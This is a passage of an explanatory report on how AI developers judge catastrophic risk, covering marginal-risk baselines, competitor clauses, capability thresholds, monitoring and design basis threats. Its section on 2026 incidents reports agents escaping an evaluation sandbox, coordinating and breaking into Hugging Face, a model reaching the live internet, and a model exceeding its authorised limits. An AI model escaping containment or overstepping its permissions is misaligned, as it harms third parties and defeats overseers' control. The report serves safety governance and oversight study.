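| Developer's previous model | 13% | 3 points | No |
| Competitor's model | 15% | 1 point | No |

The new model is equally helpful in every row. A developer that chooses its baseline after seeing the results could therefore justify either decision.

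*Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates baselines without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from baselines that include the most dangerous models already available. It finds that developers' safety policies did not consistently specify which kind they used.

A baseline without AI captures everything that AI adds, and it does not rise as models improve. But it becomes harder to reproduce as people get used to working with AI. It also counts help that attackers could get from other models anyway as part of the new model's effect.

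Internet search is a practical substitute, and the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues used it for the comparison group. But search engines now often display AI-written answers, so this baseline will also rise unless researchers block those answers.

Developers can test their own previous model thoroughly, with its safeguards on or off. The disadvantage is that the baseline rises with every release.

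A competitor's model is harder to test, and the comparison should account for its safeguards if attackers can't get past them. In the example, the 15% assumes that novices receive the model's full help. If its safeguards blocked nearly all dangerous requests, attackers would do better with the open-weight model. The baseline would then be about 9%, and the new model would need stronger safeguards after all.

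The case for including a model in the baseline is strongest for open-weight models, because anyone can download them and nobody can withdraw the copies. The EU Code applies this reasoning to theft when it exempts a model from its security commitment if people can already download a more capable model, since a thief would gain little from stealing the less capable one.

Relying on this comparison is riskier when the new model is itself open-weight. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* accepts that an open model adds little risk if it reproduces abilities that are already cheap and accessible, so it would allow lighter checks on models much less capable than the best closed ones. But it notes that most evaluations do not make this comparison systematically, and that a comparison at release cannot establish how much harm the model will cause later.

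*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns against comparing a model only with other models. A company can quickly withdraw a closed model but not an open one. A developer that publishes its weights because an equally capable closed model is available would therefore make a reversible risk permanent. The new open model would then become part of the baseline that other developers compare their models with.

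The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier AI developers, considers safety frameworks especially valuable for models that create "heightened marginal risk" and do more than offer a similarly effective alternative to existing tools. The number of models that meet this description depends on whether "existing tools" include other AI models. According to Williams and colleagues, the Forum has also warned that companies' use of marginal risk could lead to "risk creep" and suggested that more uniform practices might help.

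### How small increases add up

Risk can creep upwards even if every developer is honest, because tests can't detect small changes. Suppose a developer compares each model with the one before, and its tests miss any increase in risk below 10%. If each release raises the risk by just under 10%, every model passes. After ten releases, the risk has grown by a factor of about 2.6 (nearly 1.1¹⁰), and after twenty, by a factor of nearly seven.

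Less sensitive tests allow much faster growth:

| Largest increase that tests can miss | Growth after 5 releases | Growth after 10 releases |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.3 times | 1.6 times |
| 10% | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 25% | 3.1 times | 9.3 times |
| 100% (a doubling) | 32 times | 1,024 times |

The last row is extreme, but even the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models would probably have missed a doubling of the odds of success. These figures are upper limits, since not every release will increase the risk by the largest amount a test can miss. But the changes are unlikely to average out to zero, because developers are trying to make each model more capable than the last.

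When the baseline keeps changing, absolute risk can rise across the industry without anyone detecting it. Ziosi and colleagues, citing a 2025 paper by Alaga and Chen, call this a "boiling frog" dynamic. They contrast it with most mature industries, which judge risk against a stable baseline. Competition makes the problem worse, because one company's new model can become another's baseline.

A fixed baseline prevents much of this drift. If each release raises the risk by 9%, the second new model is about 19% more dangerous than the original. A test that can detect a 10% increase should catch this, as long as the developer compares the second model with the original and not with the model in between. Railway law similarly requires companies to count earlier small changes together.

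The EU Code seems to offer similar protection. A reference model must have completed the full assessment unless it predates the Code. A model that skipped parts of the assessment because it was "similarly safe or safer" has arguably not completed it, so a developer could not use that model as the reference for the next one. The Code does not say this explicitly, so it would help if the AI Office confirmed it.

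A developer can also set a cumulative limit, such as a 50% rise in risk before the next full assessment. If its tests can miss a 10% increase, it could count every release that passes as a 10% increase. Four releases would then count as a 46% increase, and a fifth would exceed the limit and require a full assessment. This encourages developers to improve their tests, because tests that detect smaller increases allow more releases between full assessments.

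Both remedies apply to one developer at a time. If ten developers each stay within a 50% limit, the total risk can still rise by half. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state their baseline, share more information about risk factors, and be ready to reduce the total risk by the time it becomes unacceptably high.

An absolute ceiling on risk would apply whatever the baseline, and it can be defined without a probability. For example, a regulator might forbid the unrestricted release of any model that enables novices to complete every stage of making a biological weapon, even if another such model is already available. Setting such a ceiling requires someone to decide what is acceptable in its own right, and avoiding that decision is the main convenience of using a reference system. A ceiling can also seem pointless when a dangerous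 model is already in circulation, which is when developers most want an exception.

### Clauses about competitors

Several safety frameworks contain such an exception. Williams and colleagues examined the 13 organisations that had published a safety framework by October 2025. At least six (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) referred, explicitly or implicitly, to marginal risk relative to competitors' models.

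Under its framework of April 2025, OpenAI may reduce the safeguards it requires against a danger if another developer releases a model with the relevant abilities but without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It must also announce the change, keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

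Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, allowed it to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. A broader clause, adopted in October 2024, allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent measures and in a way that posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and press the US government to regulate.

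Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. On this account, the new policy depends on how close the competitor is, whereas the earlier clause depended on whether the competitor had weaker safeguards, so even a careful competitor could now be a reason not to pause.

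Meta's 2025 framework produced a similar result through its definition of the "critical" threshold. A model reached that threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model", so two models from different companies that were equally helpful in bringing about the scenario would both fall short.

The companies mainly argue that strict safeguards on one model achieve little if attackers can use another. Anthropic describes the risk it would add in that situation as small. Google DeepMind argues that some measures protect society only if all the relevant developers adopt them. Williams and colleagues add that safeguards take time and money and may put a careful company at a disadvantage, a commercial reason that the frameworks do not give. The argument has some precedent in biosecurity, where one more laboratory working on a widely studied virus may add relatively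 little risk, but those laboratories work under strict regulation.

A company that wants to use such a clause must first find out what the competitor's model can do and how well its safeguards work. This is hard to do even for the company's own models. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 with stronger safeguards, it had not yet determined whether the model had reached the threshold that required them. Competitors may also keep their safeguards secret or exaggerate their models' abilities. Companies have sometimes tested one another's models, which helps, but a company is a poor judge of a rival's safeguards when it would save money by finding them weak.

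Even if the assessment is correct, lowering safeguards may increase the risk. Williams and colleagues point out that attackers may not know about the more dangerous model, or may find it hard to switch to, especially if they would have to run an open model themselves. Attackers might also combine two models with different strengths. Other harms, such as bad medical advice, grow with the number of users. If each of two models independently has a 1% chance of escaping human control, releasing both carries nearly twice the risk of releasing one.

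A discussion under the forum post *marginal risk is bs* raises a more basic objection. Even with only three to ten frontier developers, one developer's marginal risk can be much smaller than an equal share of the total. Suppose three developers each have an independent 80% chance of causing a catastrophe. The first two together have a 96% chance of causing at least one, and the third raises this to 99.2%. The third developer's marginal risk is only 3.2 percentage points, although its project is as dangerous as the others. By this measure, a developer appears safer when its competitors are more reckless. Another participant replies that developers instead justify their work by claiming that their involvement improves the chances of a good outcome. That may be true, but it is a claim about benefits, which a developer should have to defend separately.

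The clauses also let the least careful company set the standard for the others. OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than the other developer limits how far it can lower its safeguards but does not prevent it from lowering them. If one company had almost no safeguards, every other company with such a clause could reduce its own to just above that level. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

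Courts might not accept the companies' reasoning either. Williams and colleagues compare it to the case of a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have caused the disease. Each mine could argue that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable. An AI company that had introduced a safeguard and later weakened it would also struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the harm.

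## How company safety frameworks combine the routes

Competitor clauses are a small part of company safety frameworks, which otherwise follow a similar procedure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve frameworks and lists capability thresholds first among their shared elements. A developer chooses which dangers to track, decides what level of ability would be dangerous, tests its models for that ability, applies safeguards, judges the remaining risk and decides whether to go ahead.

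The main versions in force appear to be version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026). OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting its framework because its models were approaching or crossing the thresholds, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. It does not seem to have published the new version yet.

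### From a danger to a decision

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) gives five conditions for tracking a capability. The harm it could cause must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do before, and either sudden or impossible to reverse. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Three categories currently qualify: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. Requiring harm to be measurable keeps the framework practical but could exclude a grave danger only because nobody has a test for it.

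Other companies' thresholds cover different risks. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for misaligned AI (systems pursuing goals their developers did not intend) in high-stakes settings, and one for AI that automates research. It has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, so a model that is exceptionally good at hacking could reach OpenAI's highest level without reaching any of Anthropic's thresholds. Google DeepMind (2025) covers cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

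The developer then sets the thresholds. OpenAI has two levels in each category. A model at the High level could make existing ways of causing severe harm easier, and OpenAI must have safeguards in place before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could open up entirely new ways of causing severe harm, so the safeguards must be in place while OpenAI is still developing it. Google DeepMind has long had "critical capability levels", and in April 2026 it added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas. According to *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, in the newsletter frontierrisk, the lower levels trigger a proportionate assessment and response once a risk is significant but not yet critical.

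Developers check whether a model has reached a threshold by running benchmarks, asking experts to probe it, and sometimes bringing in outside testers. Google DeepMind calls its main tests "early-warning evaluations" because they are meant to alert developers before the model reaches the critical level.

If a model reaches a threshold, the developer applies the safeguards attached to that threshold. OpenAI's High level for cybersecurity requires controls to protect the model's weights, safeguards against misuse before any external release, and safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. Google DeepMind has raised its security requirement for misuse risks to Security Level 2+, which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups.

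Finally, people inside the company judge the residual risk. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence on the model's abilities and safeguards and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the assessment is adequate. Every three to six months, Anthropic must also publish a Risk Report explaining why it believes the benefits of its models justify their risks. Anthropic therefore allows itself to accept more risk for a larger benefit, but it has not published how much benefit would justify a given risk.

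### What a capability threshold assumes

Frameworks generally use capability thresholds in place of a risk target, rather than deriving the thresholds from a tolerated level of risk as Koessler and colleagues proposed. The developer treats a model as acceptable if it is below the threshold or has the extra safeguards the framework lists. This works only if risk rises with capability, tests reveal what a model can do, and the listed safeguards are enough.

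Risk depends on more than capability. Two equally capable models would pose different risks if one had a thousand vetted users and the other had a hundred million anonymous ones, but a capability threshold would trigger the same requirements for both. The developer can adjust its safeguards to the type of release, but it must then go back to estimating risk, and the threshold determines only when it starts.

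Tests can understate a model's ability simply because they omit basic techniques. After the first year of its policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked techniques such as giving the model several attempts and keeping the best one, though it considered the risk from these gaps low at the time. If a model solves a task on 20% of attempts, a test that allows one attempt gives it a score of 20%, but an attacker who can make ten independent attempts and recognise a correct answer succeeds 89% of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰).

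The same review found that tests in one area had not been designed to show a safety buffer the policy required. Anthropic had promised a sixfold margin, measured in the computing power used for training, between its models and a threshold. It replaced the number with informal forecasts because the science was not mature enough to support a precise buffer.

Showing that a model has not crossed a threshold also becomes harder as models improve. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it concluded that the model had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but added that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It also published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model, so that less would depend on that one judgement. The limitations listed in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) from August include the possibilities that models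 recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes and that their abilities change suddenly as they grow.

The assumption about safeguards is the weakest. Anthropic expects to keep meeting its own recommended standard for ordinary biological and chemical threats, but says it cannot make guarantees against attackers who continually adapt. OpenAI must judge whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that the framework generally doesn't specify what level of assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment". A developer could satisfy the text with strong or weak versions of a filter, a monitoring system and a ban on suspicious accounts.

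### The main provisions by route

Two other companies' frameworks use unusual criteria. Meta's 2025 framework applies its "critical" level to a model only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without it. The August 2025 version of xAI's *Risk Management Framework* contains one of the few numerical acceptance criteria: the model should answer fewer than one in 20 of the restricted requests in a test set.

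| Company | Fixed rule | Comparison | Explicit estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Keep protections at least as strong as today's; publish a Risk Report every three to six months | Help with novel weapons compared with the best AI models of 2023; competitors' safeguards | Qualitative: remaining risk from each threat, and whether benefits justify it |
| OpenAI | Safeguards before release at High; no further development at Critical until a standard for safeguards exists | Biological help compared with the tools of 2021; competitors' safeguards | Qualitative: whether safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm |
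| Google DeepMind | Security Level 2+ for misuse risks | What other developers do, for some measures | Qualitative: a stated judgement on whether the risk is acceptable |
| Meta | Stop development at the "critical" level | Whether the scenario could occur without this model | Qualitative: threat scenarios |
| xAI | Filters on certain biological and chemical requests | None prominent | Numerical: fewer than one in 20 restricted requests answered |

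Most of the fixed rules in company safety frameworks govern security, publication or the order of work, where companies have experience. The comparisons mostly measure uplift against an earlier state of technology. But the frameworks rely on an explicit estimate to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and they nearly always express that estimate in words rather than numbers.

xAI's number is easy to check, but it measures how often a model answers test requests, and gives no indication of how often harm will follow. A 5% failure rate is also high for safeguards against a persistent attacker. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have a better than even chance of at least one answer after 14 of them.

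Anthropic's August report shows that a risk estimate in words can be detailed. Its argument about misaligned models is a structured set of claims and their likelihoods. One claim is that severe and pervasive misalignment that Anthropic has not noticed is "very unlikely". Four narrower claims support it, drawing on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately corrupted training, the training of the models in question, and tests of their behaviour. A critic can dispute any one of these without disputing the rest, which is an advantage over a single verdict of "low risk".

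But readers may reach very different conclusions when they combine such words. Suppose a catastrophe requires two independent failures, each described as "unlikely". A reader who takes "unlikely" to mean 5% would put the chance of both failures at 0.25%. A reader who takes it to mean 30% would put it at 9%, which is 36 times higher, even though the two readers accept every claim in the argument.

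### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI sets two alternative criteria for the Critical level in cybersecurity, which The Decoder reproduced in *OpenAI's upcoming Codex update will hit the company's "High" cybersecurity risk level*. A model qualifies if, when equipped with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human help. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a broad goal. To reach the lower High level, a model only has to remove bottlenecks that limit attacks today, for example by automating operations against "reasonably hardened" targets.

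OpenAI justifies the higher level by saying that one person with such a model could cause a catastrophe by hacking military or industrial systems. The threshold does not specify how likely anyone is to try. OpenAI must also judge how many systems count as "many" and how strong a defence must be to count as "hardened".

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could not rule out that Astra, then an upcoming model, had reached this level. OpenAI based this finding, which it described as preliminary, on experts' assessments and several days of internal tests that showed significant advances in coding and cybersecurity.

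"Cannot rule out" is a useful standard when nobody can measure a risk. It let OpenAI tighten its controls once tests no longer showed that Astra was safe, without having to show that the model was dangerous. OpenAI had taken the same approach to biology in 2025. But the standard depends on how good the tests are. A harmless model may trigger it if the tests are too easy, and a dangerous model may go undetected if the testers fail to draw out its full ability.

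OpenAI began applying the safeguards before making any final classification. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) lists isolated test environments, restricted access to networks and tools, stronger encryption of the model's weights, and extra monitoring. OpenAI paused work on Astra that did not meet the new requirements, and said it would ask government agencies and independent organisations to test the model's cyber abilities before release.

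Later that month, OpenAI extended its monitoring to every internal use of Astra that involved tools. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes classifiers that examine the model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text and pass possible problems to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. Staff should pause the activity if they cannot establish within another 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. The system adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

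On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI classified Astra as its first model at the Critical level. OpenAI began a limited release two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI reserved the full cyber abilities for a small group of testers.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework already partly covered such a model. It called for a halt to further development until OpenAI had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The framework therefore set out the danger and the consequence, but not what would count as adequate protection. OpenAI had to decide that in the same weeks that it was deciding how quickly to proceed with Astra, when every delay was expensive.

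The halt was also less complete than a reader of the framework might have expected. Some training and testing of Astra continued in August, in environments that met the new requirements, while many other workloads were on hold. OpenAI could point out that it had not yet classified Astra as Critical, so the instruction to halt did not formally apply. But a company that halts only after a final classification can keep developing a model during the period when it knows least about it.

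The threshold still gave OpenAI a reason to disclose the test results early. It also gave outsiders a description of the danger that they could use to judge OpenAI's response, though they had no similar description of the safeguards needed.

### Anthropic's chemical and biological thresholds

Anthropic's lower threshold concerns weapons that already exist. A model crosses this threshold if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical or biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe.

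Anthropic introduced the matching safeguards, which it calls ASL-3, with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, and they are now a standing minimum. The company commits to keeping filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers" (filters trained to recognise dangerous exchanges), exempting only trusted users, constantly testing for ways around the filters, and maintaining a set of security measures. For a release such as Claude Opus 5.5, in September 2026, Anthropic needs to check whether these protections still work, without having to decide again whether the model could help a novice.

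Anthropic set a goal of finding ways around its chemical and biological filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty (a programme that pays outsiders to report such weaknesses) combined. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it built an automated system, compared it with bounties that ran from April to 11 September 2026, and recorded the goal as complete in October. The comparison is good evidence that Anthropic can search for weaknesses at least as well as those outsiders. It doesn't show how many weaknesses both missed, or how a well-funded group would fare against the filters.

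The higher threshold concerns new weapons that could do as much damage as COVID-19 or more. A model crosses it if it can "functionally substitute" for the scarce experts whose absence is now the main obstacle. Anthropic imagines a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes that could use the model to design, test, produce and spread such a weapon. Without AI better than the best models of 2023, the team could do this only by recruiting one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists.

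Anthropic judged in its June 2026 *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* that Mythos 5 without its safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" but had not crossed this threshold. The two statements are compatible under the present definition because a model might save an expert team months of work and still be unable to fill in for the specialist the team lacks.

They would have been harder to reconcile under the March 2025 policy, whose higher threshold covered models that could substantially improve the abilities of moderately resourced state weapons programmes. Anthropic adopted the current wording on 26 May 2026, two weeks before it published the judgement on Mythos 5, and said the revision would "better track the threat model of concern".

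That explanation may well be right. If a shortage of specialists prevents new weapons, testing whether the model can replace specialists is more relevant than testing whether it is helpful. But the new definition is harder to test. Researchers can recruit novices for a laboratory trial, but they cannot easily find a comparison group of well-funded weapons teams, and it would be reckless to let such a team finish its work. Outsiders also have difficulty judging whether a new definition is better or just convenient for the company when the company adopts it just before announcing that its model is below the threshold.

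There was a similar coincidence a year earlier. In the month it first applied ASL-3, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that ASL-3 security had to withstand. It argued that the main biological danger was that many people would get around the filters, and that theft of the weights by one of a few capable employees added little risk. This argument is also reasonable, but Anthropic made the change just before it had to meet the standard.

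If a model crossed the higher threshold, Anthropic would apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses and advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the most worrying threats. Its recommendations for the whole industry are stricter. They call for filters that even well-resourced attackers could not reliably defeat, and probably for security near level 4 on a five-level scale by the research organisation RAND. Level 4 is meant to stop most operations by the most capable states. Anthropic doesn't commit to meeting these recommendations on its own, arguing that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace.

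Outside its regular Risk Reports, Anthropic must publish a risk analysis when it releases a model that it considers significantly more capable than all those whose risks it has already analysed. If Opus 5.5 does not exceed Mythos 5 by that much, the judgement about Mythos 5 covers it and no separate analysis is required. This approach compares new models with a reference system, so a mistake about Mythos 5 would carry over to every later model that Anthropic considered similar.

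### How outsiders rate the frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken from risk management in safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and reduce risks, and how they govern that process. Total scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 52%.

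Almost none of the companies said in numbers how much risk they would accept. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* likewise found that frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative thresholds.

These scores rate only the written frameworks, and a company could behave more or less carefully than its framework requires. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also revised their frameworks since the scoring. A developer that stated a tolerance of one catastrophe per million years would earn a better score without becoming any safer, because nobody could check whether it was meeting that figure.

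The criticism is still fair, because a company can state its risk tolerance without a number, as a limit on what its models may enable people to do. The frameworks tend to describe the ability that triggers concern in some detail but are vague about how much risk may remain.

Zvi Mowshowitz raises a related objection to version 3 of Anthropic's policy. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls it "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", because so much depends on whether Anthropic considers an argument strong and because Anthropic can change the text at any time. Anthropic answers that earlier versions with specific lists of controls were too rigid for dangers that nobody understood well in advance. It concedes that companies may disagree about what makes an argument good, and thinks third parties should ultimately decide.

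### Requirements before and after the incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 tested how much companies had decided in advance in their safety frameworks. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

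OpenAI had foreseen part of this. In its framework, it warned that models able to get around sandboxes (closed environments for running untrusted code) or monitoring could undermine its control over every other risk. At the High level, the framework required safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use. But these agents were still being evaluated, and the requirement did not clearly cover that stage.

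Most of OpenAI's response came afterwards. It stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet, then restored more limited access after reviewing individual workloads. In August it announced a two-week pause in some training of models meant for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. The framework's thresholds had not specified how long a pause should last or what evidence would end it.

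OpenAI later replayed the July incident with its new monitoring. The system raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. This was an easy test because the designers already knew what had happened. In an unplanned incident on 20 September, a model in training used a mistake in the network's settings to reach the live internet. The monitoring flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later.

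OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. It has since built a system that can halt a research workload within 35 seconds of an order to stop. These figures measure how quickly the company can notice and limit a failure, rather than the risk of one, and the company can rehearse that response.

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October fits the framework least well. In internal tests, the model did not reliably stay within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). OpenAI's thresholds concern what a model can do, but the problem here was what the model tended to do. A company could have followed the capability thresholds fully and still had no reason under them to withhold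 the model.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) turns some of these lessons into rules. A model must now pass one safety review before it moves from research to use by employees, and another before release. Frontier models must be trained without live internet access. OpenAI has also introduced safety cases, although in September it called them an "aspirational north star", as The Indian Express reported in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

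Anthropic had similar trouble, disclosing in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Its policy has no cyber threshold, so the models' hacking ability triggered no particular safeguards. The policy does allow Anthropic to pause in circumstances it does not list, and in November the company paused the general release of new advanced models. It also delayed the early training of its next model by six weeks and introduced a 14-day wait before using a newly trained model to research future ones. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the training delay as a proactive step rather than a response to a particular danger, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

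Both companies therefore did more in 2026 than their thresholds demanded. That speaks well of the decision-makers, but others under more commercial pressure might have read the same frameworks and continued. AI developers have voluntarily begun to go back and add requirements when a new hazard comes to light, as railway law requires of railways. The clearest results are rules such as the ban on live internet access during training, which an inspector could check without knowing the probability of a catastrophe.

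## Requirements that do not depend on a probability

Nuclear security, safety engineering and British law offer several ways to set requirements when nobody can measure the risk. Most still involve some judgement about likelihood, such as whether an attacker is credible, but this is much rougher than an annual probability.

### Design basis threats

Nobody can calculate how often someone will try to steal plutonium. Nuclear operators instead protect it against a design basis threat, the most severe attacker that their security must withstand. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements* (2021) sets out the method, which describes an attacker by number of people, funding, skills, tools, persistence and help from insiders, among other attributes.

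A government uses intelligence to list possible attackers, then removes those who lack the ability or the motive to cause unacceptable harm. It should not remove an attacker because existing security would stop them, since the operator might later drop that security. It should also hesitate to remove a very capable attacker who only seems to lack a motive. The government then groups the remaining attackers into types, each with attributes that could realistically occur together. It may set their capabilities higher to allow for poor data, or lower if the protection would cost too much. The regulator gives these attacker types to operators, who work out attack scenarios, design their security to defeat them, and submit a plan for the regulator to evaluate.

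A design basis threat is a decision about what to defend against. The IAEA's *Design Basis Threat Helps to Strengthen Physical Protection Systems* describes it as "not intended to be a statement about actual, prevailing threats".

To limit biological misuse of an AI model, a regulator might require its safeguards to withstand two people with undergraduate biology degrees, $50,000, six months, as many ordinary accounts as they can open, and every published jailbreak (a method of getting around a model's refusals), but no help from inside the company. The limit could be useful answers to no more than two of 100 dangerous questions, which the regulator chooses and keeps secret. The developer would hire several teams with at least these resources, pay them for each success and count the useful answers. Testing whether these people can succeed does not require estimating how likely an attack is,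 and an outside evaluator can repeat the test.

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) proposes a similar measurement, a curve that relates the time people spend evading safeguards to the number of harmful requests they complete. To estimate risk from the curve, a developer also needs to know how much time would-be attackers are willing to spend, which is very hard to find out. A design basis threat replaces that unknown with a chosen figure, such as six months.

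Company safety frameworks rarely describe attackers in detail. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, James Zhang (2026) compared how twelve developers' frameworks describe them. Magic, a small AI company, described someone with the skills of a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others used labels such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them, and Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia described no attacker at all. Zhang proposes that developers specify the attacker's technical skill, knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time before they test. These details affect how the test should be designed, for example how many attempts it should allow at each question.

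Developers have a better example to follow for preventing theft. RAND (2024) defined five categories of attacker who might steal a model's weights, from amateurs to the most capable states, and matched a security level to each. The second category, according to Zhang, includes one skilled person with a few weeks, a budget of up to $10,000 and their own equipment. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore et al., 2026) extends the scheme to the research ideas behind AI progress. It describes what an organisation would probably need to protect a given idea from a given attacker, and leaves others to decide which attackers to resist.

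Passing the test is weaker evidence than it seems, because a different team might have got through. Zhang quotes the researcher David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators in 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Time is also a problem, because a developer that releases a model every few months can't spend six months on one test. It could hire twelve people for one month instead of two people for six months, but they would have less time to learn from their failures.

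Even safeguards that pass every test do not cover attackers more capable than the design basis threat. Similarly, the Fukushima nuclear plant flooded in 2011 when it was hit by a tsunami more than twice as high as the one it was prepared for. In nuclear security, the state takes primary responsibility for attackers beyond the design basis threat, because an operator may be unable to stop them. Frontier AI in general has no similar division of responsibility. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues think that organisations may need government help to reach the top two security levels, and a company can't assume it will get that help.

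Choosing the threat also brings back some of the judgement that the method was meant to avoid. A regulator that excludes teams with five PhD biologists from the threats considered has in effect decided that such teams are too rare, or too expensive to stop. This is still easier to debate than a probability of 5 × 10⁻⁷, because people can argue about whether a particular kind of attacker exists. Bloomfield and Rushby add that a set of worst cases has to cover every important kind of event, which may be difficult for AI. For example, a developer might prepare for skilled biologists and overlook a patient amateur who combines three models.

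A developer should not be the only one to decide which attacker its safeguards must withstand. It can make them look adequate by choosing a weaker attacker, and it has most reason to do so just before a release. The IAEA gives the final decision to a public authority and suggests reviewing the threat about every 12 to 18 months, or sooner if an event changes the threat. AI would need more frequent reviews, since a description of cyberattackers from early 2025 was out of date by November.

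### Defence in depth

A developer can also rely less on any one safeguard by requiring several layers, so that an attacker who gets past one still has to defeat the others. Against misuse, the layers might be a model's training to refuse, a filter on its answers, and staff who look for suspicious accounts. Ziosi and colleagues give an example of a safety goal that suits this approach and contains no probability: "no single failure shall cause loss of life".

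If each of three layers fails one time in ten, and the failures are independent, all three fail together one time in 1,000 (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). The failures are not independent if some attacks exploit a weakness that all three layers share, such as poor understanding of a rare language. In the table, each layer's failure rate stays at one in ten, and only the share of attacks that defeat all three layers at once changes.

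| Attacks that exploit a shared weakness | Attacks that defeat all three layers |
|---|---|
| None | 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 507 |
| 1% | 1 in 93 |
| 5% | 1 in 20 |
| 9% | 1 in 11 |

Testing each layer by itself would give the same result in every row. With a shared weakness of only 1%, the safeguards fail about ten times as often as simple multiplication suggests, and more layers of the same kind barely help. A fourth layer would reduce the chance of failure from one in 93 to one in 99, compared with a reduction from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 if failures were independent. The developer would do better to look for the shared weakness than to add another layer.

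Attackers also look for the weakness. Once a working method spreads, the share of attacks that exploit the weakness can rise from 1% to nearly all within days, and the layers then offer almost no protection.

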